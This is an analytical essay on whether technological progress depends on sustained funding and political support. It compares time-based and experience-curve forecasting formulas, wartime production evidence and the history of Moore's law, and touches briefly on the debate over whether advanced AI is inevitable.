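# Does technological progress depend on continued political and financial support, and what does that mean for long-run forecasts?

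## The claim that progress needs continued support

Technology forecasters try to estimate what machines and methods will be able to do, and by when. In their most familiar technique, trend extrapolation, they measure how fast something improved in the past and assume it will keep improving at that rate. This works as long as whatever produced the past rate continues. That depends on physics and engineering, and also on whether people keep funding and allowing the work, which a trend line does not show.

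Computing is the most familiar example. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2001) estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every nineteen months. Chip makers treated one part of this trend, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), as a target. If manufacturers stopped building factories, governments stopped funding research, and customers stopped buying new machines, existing computers would go on working, but there would be no new ones to continue the trend.

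Support here means the willingness of governments, investors, customers and the public to keep paying for a technology and to permit it. Effort means the resources that support provides, including money, researchers, production and, for artificial intelligence, computing power. A withdrawal is a large and lasting cut in support, whatever the cause.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that progress requires effort, and almost nobody denies it. Crawford (2022), on why some inventions took so long to appear, starts from the rule that an invention will not happen if it is technically impossible or has no market. Even people who call a technology inevitable usually mean that somebody will always be willing to do the work.

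The history of the transistor illustrates both points fairly well. Bell Labs announced its transistor in 1948, and two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris independently produced one about two months later. Kevin Kelly describes what followed in *Progression of the Inevitable*. France put its science money into nuclear power, and Westinghouse, which saw no home market for transistors, closed the laboratory. The United States chose to modernise its telephone system and invested heavily in semiconductors. Progress in Paris stopped for lack of support, but this hardly affected the world trend because the United States was funding the technology.

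A stronger form of the claim holds that a steady trend requires steady effort, and possibly effort that keeps growing. The best-known evidence is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises it as showing that research productivity (roughly, the progress that a given amount of research yields) may be halving about every 13 years. If the rate of progress is research productivity multiplied by research effort, effort has to double every 13 years, or grow about 5.5 percent a year, to hold that rate constant. After 39 years, the same rate of progress takes eight times as much effort. If this is even approximately right, a steady trend may depend on rapidly growing spending, and a level budget is a reason to expect the trend to slow.

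The strongest form of the claim adds that the effort rests on decisions people can reverse. Legislatures vote on budgets every year, investors can sell, regulators can refuse a licence, and voters can change their minds. So anyone who forecasts the technology is also forecasting those decisions, whether or not they say so. An honest forecast is conditional on a stated level of support, for example "by 2045, if spending keeps growing at its present rate".

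Most of the disagreement is about this last form of the claim. Someone can accept that progress needs effort, and even that the effort must grow, and still think the effort is never seriously in doubt.

### The case that technology advances regardless

The opposing view is usually called technological determinism. The term covers both the idea that technology develops by an internal logic and the idea that technology shapes society. Only the first matters for forecasting dates. If each step makes the next one possible, and someone always takes it, then the sequence is more or less fixed and politics makes little difference.

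The oldest systematic evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarizes their conclusion that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any single inventor. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took their telephone designs to the patent office on the same day in 1876. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Kelly adds that six teams in four countries arrived at the same formula for a chain reaction during the Second World War, even though secrecy kept the nuclear programmes from learning from each other.

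Brian Potter, who writes on the history of technology, asked how soon inventions are made after they become possible. He had an AI model estimate the earliest plausible date for 166 major inventions, and (Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom* quotes the results at length. Of these inventions, 64 percent came within 50 years of that date. Potter also asked for a later date, when the invention would have been straightforward. All 60 inventions after 1900 came within 50 years of that later date, and three quarters came within ten. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) concludes that most inventions could not have come much earlier than they did. Potter warns that the dates are an AI's best guesses. Another limit is that a list of major inventions includes only things that somebody eventually invented.

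The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous simultaneous discoveries leave out the discoveries nobody duplicated. This limits how far such lists support determinism. Surveys of whole fields have found that something like 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers are independently duplicated, and far fewer patents are. If the chance of a rival finding a given idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, then after twenty years it is still more likely than not that nobody else has found it. Duplication is more likely for ideas that look important in advance. With a 10 percent annual chance, the probability that nobody else makes the discovery within twenty years drops to 12 percent. This fits with Potter's separate finding that multiple invention was extremely common among major inventions, reported in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025).

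Important ideas have backup discoverers because many people are working on them. In structural biology, where the records are unusually good, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that a technology can survive the loss of one inventor, company or even country, but poor evidence that it can survive a general withdrawal of support, since the duplicates come from widespread effort. It also concerns first working versions, and inventing the transistor twice is a different achievement from making transistors cheaper every year for six decades.

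In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that people wrongly expect the future to resemble the present. He concedes that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. But he says a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so overall progress stays exponential. He supports this with a century of computing data in which, on his reading, wars and recessions, including the Great Depression, had almost no effect. If the worst economic collapse of the century did not slow the trend, forecasters can perhaps disregard changes in funding.

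Nordhaus's figures make it hard to accept that outside events don't affect progress in computing. He found only small gains in the century before the Second World War, perhaps a factor of ten, or a little over 2 percent a year. Growth then rose to 55 percent a year. His later paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also reports a major break in the trend around the war, when the British and American militaries paid for some of the first electronic computers. The timing does not prove that military money caused the break, since the electronics had also matured.

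Even if Kurzweil's curve were smooth, it would not show that support was irrelevant, because support might have been steady as well. Those who think progress depends on support and those who don't would both expect an unbroken trend when funding is unbroken. A case where effort fell a long way and the trend held would distinguish the two views.

Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, does not provide this either. Modis says the computing trend is the middle of one large S-curve, and Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will level off. Both fit curves to past data. Fisher and Severini note that Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, while use in the United States is now near 92 percent.

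### Inevitable AI, and a reply

The boldest recent version is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The argument relies partly on simultaneous invention and partly on competition. The founders say nuclear power, the obvious counterexample, was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that AI capable of replacing human workers is more like nuclear weapons, because any country that refuses it will fall behind.

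In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies with examples of technologies that societies could have used but did not. The Aztecs, for instance, put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also points out that governments and investors funded renewable energy long before it could compete, and that the United States went to the Moon without ordinary economic incentives to do so. He argues that the AI boom came from choices that looked commercially odd at the time. Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* calls the supposed inevitability of human-level AI "a choice masquerading as fate".

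Drago's sharpest criticism is that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology that fails to arrive was not decisive enough. This seems only half right, because one can judge in advance whether a technology has close substitutes and whether it pays off quickly. But the Mechanize essay gives little weight to a generation of restraint on human cloning because the advantages would take decades to appear. That reasoning does leave a lot of room to explain away counterexamples.

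For a forecaster, the more useful passage is the one where Barnett and colleagues concede that bans and regulation can cause delay. Something that will happen eventually could happen in 2030 or in 2090, so determinism could be true over centuries and still not help a forecaster choose a date.

Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. On their account, this belief helps sustain funding, so losing it would put the trend in AI progress at risk.

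### Momentum and competition

The historian Thomas Hughes proposed the idea of technological momentum as a middle position between "technology drives itself" and "society decides". He thought the balance shifts as a technology ages. While it is young, people can still choose whether to build it and what to use it for. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, suppliers, and institutions that depend on it. By then it is hard to steer and begins to look as if it develops by itself.

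Momentum gives a forecaster a reason to treat a thirty-year-old industry and a five-year-old government programme differently, even if charts of their progress look alike. But momentum still consists of support. The people and capital committed to a system make that support harder to withdraw, and so less likely to be withdrawn, but withdrawal remains possible. Momentum may also do more to keep an existing system running than to keep it improving. A company can run its plants for decades while cutting the research that would have made the next plant better.

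In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe asked when the determinist view is roughly correct. His answer depends partly on scale. Technology can look as if it follows a set path when viewed across centuries and whole civilisations, but someone who studies one project closely will see people arguing and making choices. He proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism behind the large-scale pattern. States and firms that fail to adopt a powerful technology lose ground to those that do, so the range of workable choices narrows over time, even if nobody wants that outcome.

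Competition supports the Mechanize argument better than simultaneous invention does, but only under certain conditions. Technology should look autonomous when rivals are strong, the advantage is large and quick, and no agreement restrains the rivals. The pressure disappears if the rivalry ends or the advantage turns out to be small. Competition is therefore one source of support, and a forecaster who relies on it should ask how long it will last.

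### Trends, milestones and ways of stopping

A trend is a measured quantity changing over time, such as the cost of a calculation. A milestone is a level of performance or an event whose date is being forecast, such as a computer a thousand times faster than today's or a crewed landing on Mars. People often forecast a milestone by extending a trend until it reaches the required level, but this can go wrong even when the trend is sound. The milestone may be vague. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) marks no clear threshold, and that the effects that matter will depend on slow adoption (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The milestone may also need a purchase that the trend does not include. For example, even if rockets become cheaper, someone still has to pay for a crewed mission to Mars.

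A trend can also slow down or stall. In a slowdown, improvement continues at a lower rate. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. A stall is a long period in which the trend stops or slows sharply. For example, the speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976.

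At 55 percent a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about 16 years. A ten-year stall in the middle extends that to 26 years, and slowing to 20 percent a year from the start extends it to 38. A slowdown to a growth rate that still seems healthy can therefore delay progress more than a complete ten-year stop.

A lost capability is worse than either, because people can no longer do something they once did. Drago's example is Roman concrete, which builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. Supersonic passenger flight is a more recent, partial loss. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a replacement. The aerodynamics are still in the textbooks, but the production line, suppliers and trained crews are gone, and anyone who wants to resume the trend must first pay to rebuild them.

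## Separating the effect of effort from the effect of time

Effort usually grows over time, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowers a technology's cost. Forecasters have two standard formulas, one based on time and one on effort. For most technologies, the two give almost identical results for the past but very different predictions for what happens once support stops growing.

Both formulas describe unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one aircraft, one transistor or one tonne of aluminium. Cost leaves out much of what people mean by progress, but it lets us compare very different products, and long records of it exist.

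### Two formulas for falling cost

In the time formula, cost depends only on the date and falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is the number of years since the start, B is the cost at the start, and m is the yearly rate of decline. Moore's law is the best-known example, and researchers often use its name for any cost that falls this way, including the cost of beer.

In the experience formula, cost depends on how many units producers have made so far:

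cost = C × x^(−w)

x is cumulative production (every unit made to date), C is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of x cuts cost by the same percentage, which is 20 percent if w is 0.32. This relationship is called the experience curve, or Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aircraft factories in 1936.

The lessons producers learn are often mundane. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes a study of a car plant's first year after a major redesign. Two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly, so workers traced the fault to one moulded component and fixed it by adjusting the chemistry of the plastic. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, following a straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales.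 When the plant added a second shift, the new shift matched the experienced shift's defect rate on its first full day, so the learning was in the plant's procedures more than in individual workers.

The choice of formula implies a position on whether progress depends on support. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the time formula as the view that progress is "inexorable" and does not depend on anything people control, such as research. It describes cumulative production as a stand-in for the effort people have invested. A forecaster who extends a trend over time is therefore assuming, usually without meaning to, that progress does not depend on support.

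### Why past data fit both formulas

Successful technologies tend to sell in exponentially growing numbers. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g:

x = A × e^(gt)

Solving this for time gives t = ln(x/A) / g. Putting that into the time formula gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

When cost falls at a constant exponential rate m and production grows at a constant exponential rate g, cost follows the experience formula with exponent w = m/g. Costs will therefore fit both a time trend and an experience curve perfectly, whether time or experience is driving them down. For example, if cost falls 20 percent every two years (m = 0.112) while production doubles every two years (g = 0.347), the experience exponent is 0.32 whatever the true cause.

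Nagy and colleagues credit this algebra to Sahal and checked it on 62 technologies. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of them, and the measured values of w were close to m/g.

Falling costs can also cause output to grow. Clancy imagines a solar industry whose costs fall 20 percent every two years regardless of how many panels it makes, and whose customers double their purchases each time the price falls by that much. Cost would fall 20 percent with every doubling of output, but the lower price would be causing the extra output. A government that bought extra panels to push costs down would not make them fall any faster.

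Real cases are probably mixtures. In a 2014 paper, Nordhaus worked out what an analyst would measure if experience and time both lowered cost while demand also grew by itself. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, whose wartime study comes up below, give the result as

measured exponent = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

where b is the true effect of experience, a is the yearly decline due to time, d is the yearly growth in demand that would happen anyway, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls one percent. Take a true experience effect of 0.1, which means a 7 percent saving per doubling. Add a 5 percent yearly decline from time, 10 percent yearly growth in demand, and ε of 1. The measured exponent is then 0.4, a saving of 24 percent per doubling. The analyst would have overstated the effect of experience more than threefold, and the chart would look excellent.

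Including both time and experience in one statistical model usually doesn't work. Experience is measured by cumulative production, a running total that smooths out the ups and downs of individual years. Its logarithm therefore rises in nearly a straight line over time, so the model cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. When Nagy and colleagues tried a combined formula of this kind, it fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison.

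### When output stops growing

Suppose production has doubled every two years for a long time, and cost has fallen 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. A formula based on time and one based on cumulative production both fit this record exactly. Then buyers stop increasing their orders, and yearly output stays constant for ten years.

The time formula's forecast is unchanged. Ten years contain five two-year periods, and 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33, so cost falls to about 33 percent of today's level.

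The experience formula uses the total number of units made. If annual output has long doubled every two years, that total equals only about 2.9 years of current output (1 divided by 0.347). Ten years of level production raise it to 12.9 years' worth, about 4.5 times as much, or 2.16 doublings. Cost then falls to 0.8^2.16, about 62 percent of today's level.

| Output over the next ten years | Cost after ten years, time formula | Cost after ten years, experience formula |
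|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every two years | 33% | 33% |
| Stays at today's rate | 33% | 62% |
| Falls to half of today's rate | 33% | 72% |
| Stops | 33% | 100% |

The difference looks larger when expressed as a date. Suppose the milestone is a cost of 33 percent of today's and output stays constant. The time formula still puts the milestone ten years away. On the experience formula, the industry needs five more doublings of cumulative production, which take 2.9, 5.8, 11.5, 23 and 46 years, or about 89 years in total. This delay occurs even though nothing has been cancelled and factories produce as much as they do today.

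If production stops, the experience formula predicts that costs will stop falling. Even that may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that producers never forget what they have learned.

### Which formula has forecast better

Nagy and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of forecasting formulas, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other areas. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

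The experience formula was the most accurate. The time formula was nearly as accurate, though it did somewhat worse at long horizons. A third formula, in which cost depends on the current year's output (economies of scale), did worse over short horizons. These differences were all small. Errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one formula to another, and they grew steadily with the length of the forecast. For household solar electricity in 2030, the time formula gave a best estimate of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour and an expected range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

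The comparison gives limited evidence about the effect of support. Nagy and colleagues remark that annual production rarely fell much in their database, so it contains few cases where the formulas would give clearly different forecasts. They also scored the experience formula on its forecast of cost at a given level of cumulative production. Someone forecasting the real future would have to forecast production too. The experience formula therefore won narrowly with information that a forecaster would not have, namely how much support the technology went on to receive.

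Later tests gave similar results. François Lafond and colleagues compared the two formulas on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The experience formula was only slightly more accurate, and in the vast majority of cases the two made errors of similar size in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert judgment and both formulas all underestimated how fast costs would fall. So a forecaster can't treat agreement between the formulas as confirmation, because they draw on the same history and tend to make the same errors.

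### Wartime production as a natural experiment

In the ideal test Clancy describes, someone would pick technologies at random, raise their production enormously, and later cut it to very little, all for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War came reasonably close. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production to separate the effect of effort from the effect of time.

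The Second World War helps because orders depended mainly on the fighting and only slightly on price, which removes most of the reverse causation from lower prices to larger orders. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 the government's twelve criteria for placing contracts included price. By March 1942 it had only three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Lafond and colleagues concede that the separation is imperfect, since a cheaper aircraft may have won some orders from a similar, more expensive one.

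Production also rose steeply, levelled off and fell within about five years. Cumulative production therefore no longer rose in step with time, so there was some chance of separating their effects with a statistical model.

Their clearest example is the M-20, an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month by September, and Ford had cut it sharply by the following spring. Production later recovered somewhat but never returned to the peak. The labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously, even while output was dropping. If the savings had come from a high rate of output, they should have shrunk when output fell, so Lafond and colleagues conclude that the savings depended on cumulative production. The example alone does not rule out the time formula, which also predicts falling cost when output drops. But the M-20's labour hours lie close to a straight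 line against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, through both the boom and the cut.

Lafond and colleagues then assembled three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft made at particular plants, along with 5 types of ship and 23 products from Ford's archives. The second gives an early-war and a late-war cost for each of 523 military products of all kinds. Some of its data come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for ten categories of War Department contracts.

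In each dataset, they compared how fast cost fell with how fast experience (cumulative production) grew. They counted the decline that occurred regardless of how fast experience grew as the effect of time, and the additional decline where experience grew faster as the effect of experience.

| Dataset | Average monthly fall in cost | Share linked to experience | Share linked to time |
|---|---|---|---|
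| Labour hours per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 10 categories | 0.8% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. They kept that conclusion in the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), where they call both important "in roughly similar proportions".

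The equal split averages three rather different results, some firmer than others. The result from the labour data is the least sensitive to the choice of statistical method. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each category may have its own time trend, but the margins of error are too wide to rule it out. The estimates also depend on how much of each product factories had made before the war, which nobody recorded. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed prior experience equal to 20 percent of wartime output, because American factories had built roughly 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other assumptions often raise the share due to time, but Lafond and colleagues could not get it above about 70 percent without implausible figures.

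If an analyst ignores time, the labour data show a 20 percent saving per doubling of cumulative production, the same figure Wright found in 1936. The estimate falls to about 14 percent when the preferred model includes time, and for the 523 products it is about 4 percent. A forecaster who takes a published learning rate at face value will probably overestimate both the gains from extra production and the damage from a cut.

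### Large differences between products

Results varied widely around the average. Contract prices for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing, rose during the war, perhaps because manufacturers had already made them for generations. The estimated effect of experience on medical and chemical supplies changed sign when the calculation included time. An earlier study of wartime shipbuilding found that savings differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management was an important factor. Lafond and colleagues advise checking a product's own history for a link between experience and cost before relying on one.

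The B-17 Flying Fortress bomber is the most awkward case for the view that cumulative production lowers costs. Mishina's 1999 study of the Boeing plant in Seattle that built it used data good enough to account for how much machinery each worker had. Productivity there stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, and Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues say this result does not generalise to the rest of their data.

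The two results disagree, but under either one, losing orders slows or stops improvement. If the M-20 is typical, a plant that loses orders keeps improving for a while, but more slowly because it gains experience more slowly. If the B-17 is typical, improvement needs rising output and stops as soon as output falls. The B-17 result counts against the experience formula, but it fits even less well with a trend that continues regardless of orders.

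How far these results apply elsewhere is also limited because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while many of today's technologies improve through a succession of new designs. Clancy notes the same limit, and would not count on learning by doing where a technology needs a completely different method of manufacture.

### What the "time" half contains

In the model behind the wartime result, "time" covers whatever lowered costs without tracking production of the particular product, and much of that may be effort that others funded. The result therefore doesn't show that about half of progress would happen without effort.

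Federal research spending is the most obvious omitted variable. It grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly figures for each product. Since research probably rose both over time and with production, they think leaving it out could have inflated the estimated effects of both time and experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist found similar evidence in a study of renewable energy. When they added research spending to their model, the estimated effect of time changed, while the effect of experience stayed fairly stable.

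Progress that comes from new machinery can also look like an effect of time. Using data from individual factories, Bahk and Gort found that the effect of calendar time vanished or reversed once they accounted for the age of the equipment. The apparent general progress had reached the factories through machines that someone had designed, built and sold. Knowledge also spreads between industries, so a better machine tool developed for engines makes armoured cars cheaper.

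However, Lafond and colleagues tested for spillovers by adding total war production to their model, and its effect was inconsistent and rarely significant. Total war production is a crude measure, because it treats a dollar spent on boots the same as a dollar spent on machine tools, but the result does mean that the wartime data don't prove that the half attributed to time came from other people's effort.

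Separating the two effects matters when support falls. Suppose half of the decline in the earlier example came from time and half from experience. If output stayed at today's level, cost after ten years would be about 45 percent of today's, and it would reach the 33 percent milestone in about 15 years. If production stopped completely, it would take about 20. These milder delays apply only if the wider economy keeps producing the knowledge and equipment behind the half that comes from time. Cancelling one government programme in a thriving economy may leave that half intact. A depression, or the collapse of a whole supplier industry, would probably shrink both halves.

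### Improvement before anything is on sale

The experience formula also works poorly early in a technology's life, before there is any commercial production to count. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly during this period. Taken literally, the formula implies that this cannot happen.

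Funk and Magee attribute the gains to deliberate research and development that created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Production is therefore only one measure of effort, and often a poor one for a young technology. While a technology is still in the laboratory, a forecaster should track research budgets and staff. Such a technology can improve for a long time without customers if someone keeps funding the research.

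The two kinds of effort also overlap in established industries. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of a large chemical producer, which found that cumulative production and falling cost were most closely linked in products that had their own research projects. The company's accumulated output influenced which research was worthwhile, and the research then lowered the cost. An analyst who looked only at production would have attributed the entire fall in cost to learning by doing.

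### Research effort and ideas that get harder to find

Economists have a more direct way to put research into a forecast. They multiply research effort by research productivity, and in one common version productivity falls as a field advances:

growth rate of A = θ × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, often measured as an effective number of researchers, and θ measures how fertile the field is. If β is above zero, each advance means the next percentage gain takes more research effort, so the same team produces slower growth each year. Holding the growth rate of A steady then requires S to grow at β times that rate.

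The best-known example in Bloom and colleagues' work on falling research productivity is the chip industry, where doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers required grew by 6 to 7 percent a year over roughly 45 years, so each two-year doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

With these figures, the equation implies that if chip companies had frozen research effort at some point, density would have been about 14 times higher ten years later, instead of the 32 times on trend. If they had halved it, density would have been about 4.5 times higher. These results assume that research productivity keeps falling as it has and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. The second assumption is probably too generous, because rival teams partly duplicate each other's work.

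*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), by contrast, lists it as an established finding that the level of effort in a field is unimportant to its rate of progress. In its model, fields improve at different rates at least partly for technical reasons, such as how many components interact, so that changing one part upsets the others. This may well explain why computing has improved so much faster than most industries, and it is a good reason not to assume that doubling a field's funding would double its rate of progress. In the equation, θ and β differ from field to field. It doesn't follow that any field would keep improving at the same rate if its researchers stopped work, because comparing well-funded fields with less well-funded ones provides little evidence about what happens when a field's funding collapses.

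The research equation and the experience formula give the same rule for a freeze. If effort has been growing at a steady rate g and then stays level for T years, the share of the expected progress that still happens is

ln(1 + gT) / (gT)

with progress measured in doublings of performance or halvings of cost. For chip research, with effort growing about 6.5 percent a year, roughly 77 percent of a decade's expected doublings would survive a freeze. In the earlier example, where output had doubled every two years, the figure is 43 percent. If effort had doubled every year, it would be 30 percent. A technology that advanced on rapidly growing effort therefore has more to lose from a merely level budget than one that advanced on slowly growing effort, even if their past trends look identical on a chart.

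## Finding out who pays for a trend, and why

The risk that effort will be frozen or cut depends on who supplies it and what they get in return. Two technologies with the same past trend and annual spending can face very different risks if one is funded by sales and the other depends on a yearly vote.

To find out who pays for a trend, a forecaster can list the large items of spending behind it, such as research, factories and purchases of the product, and record who paid for each, what they expected in return, and what would make them stop. The answers often differ between items, since a government may pay for the research while customers pay for the factories. The forecaster can then check whether sales of today's product cover the cost of developing the next one. It also helps to trace the money back a step, because a supplier's sales figures look the same whether its customers buy equipment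 out of profits or with money from investors.

Most payers fit one of four types.

| Payer | What it expects | What would make it stop | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pursuing a political goal | Prestige, or a win over a rival | Reaching the goal, a new government, the end of the rivalry | Wording and deadline of the goal, yearly budget votes |
| State with a lasting need | Defence, energy security, a domestic supply | The need fades, or something cheaper meets it | Whether spending survived past changes of government |
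| Investors expecting future profit | A better return than they could get elsewhere | Lower expectations, higher interest rates, a long wait | Losses compared with revenue, and how long the cash will last |
| Customers buying today's product | Something useful now | A substitute, a recession, a product that is already good enough | Price without subsidy, how often buyers replace the product |

A political goal is a poor basis for a long forecast because support ends when the goal is met, just as it does when the effort fails. Customers are usually the steadiest payers, but they don't decide to fund a trend. When they buy a telephone, the manufacturer decides how much of the price to spend on developing a better one. If buyers stop caring about the improvement, sales can hold up for decades while the trend stalls.

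A trend is self-financing when sales of the current product pay for the next improvement as well as for production. Suppose an industry spends a share s of its sales on research and new plant, and could spend at most a share m before its owners gave up. If the cost of keeping the trend going grows at rate h and sales grow at rate v, the industry can pay its own way for about

T = ln(m/s) / (h − v)

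years. An industry that spends 15 percent of sales, could spend 30 percent, and faces costs growing 12 percent a year against sales growing 7 percent has about 14 years left. Rising research costs, such as those Bloom and colleagues measured in the chip industry, are therefore affordable as long as the market grows at the same pace.

### Moore's law as a forecast about cost

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in 1965. He argued that processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many components engineers put on it, so adding more lowers the cost of each. Past some point, defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi's sceptical 2002 history, reports that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components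 per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore plotted five points, saw this number doubling every year, and forecast 65,000 components on a chip by 1975.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth into its causes. Chips about 20 times larger and finer lines that made them 32 times denser together accounted for a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer layouts that wasted less space. Moore thought engineers had nearly exhausted that source, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. He also expected defects to keep falling as long as the reduction had "sufficient economic merit to justify the effort".

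In the early 1960s few private buyers wanted integrated circuits, which cost more than the hand-wired parts they replaced. The only real customers were NASA and the American military, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. NASA was working towards a political goal, the Moon landing, while the military had a lasting need for light and reliable electronics. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, gives the government's share of all purchases as 100 percent in 1962, 72 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1968. Total sales grew from roughly $4 million to $312 million over those six years, so the government's share fell because private customers arrived, even as its own purchases grew nearly thirtyfold.

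Chip makers helped bring those customers in. Berlin writes that Fairchild cut its prices until an integrated circuit cost less than the separate parts. Tuomi adds that Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague, promised to sell chips for far less than they then cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. For a while, then, Fairchild's owners were financing the trend on the expectation that it would continue.

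After that, shrinking transistors largely paid for itself. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) explains the incentive. If engineers fit twice as many transistors on a wafer, they can make about twice as many chips of the same design, but processing the wafer costs much less than twice as much. If it costs 30 percent more, each chip costs 35 percent less, and the manufacturer profits even if no customer wants a more complex chip. Making chips more complex also depended on the design software industry. Without design software, the number of transistors per chip would have levelled off at around 150,000 in the early 1980s, because firms could not have hired enough engineers to draw the circuits.

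### How the forecast became a target

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie disputes the idea that technologies follow natural paths. He argues that a steady pattern of improvement lasts partly because the people involved believe it will. Engineers who expect a new generation of chips in two years design products for it, suppliers build the tools, and managers approve the money for fear of falling behind. The chips then arrive on time, which confirms the belief. Gordon Moore eventually said much the same about his own law, which he said "almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

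Belief alone would not have kept firms on schedule. Until the late 1970s, American companies made almost all the world's chips, and when several of them were late with a new generation, the whole generation was delayed. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry changed this by bringing Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi into a joint research programme from 1976 to 1979 and paying about $250 million, 40 percent of the cost. The Japanese firms concentrated on DRAM, the standard memory chip, which every computer needed and customers chose mainly on price.

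Most American firms tried to introduce techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips that would also serve the next generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three quarters of world DRAM sales. From then on, a firm lost money if it fell behind the industry's schedule or tried to get too far ahead of it. A late chip had to compete with rivals who had already cut their prices, and an overambitious chip usually ended up late. Memory density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, more steadily than before. The Japanese state had paid to create a competitor, and the competition then kept firms spending their customers' money on better chips.

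Intel, which Moore and Noyce founded in 1968, had a further reason to promote the law. The company could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the materials and equipment in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his associates campaigned for the law throughout the industry and created roadmaps, first national and then international, that set the direction and pace of innovation. The American industry association issued national roadmaps in 1994 and 1997.

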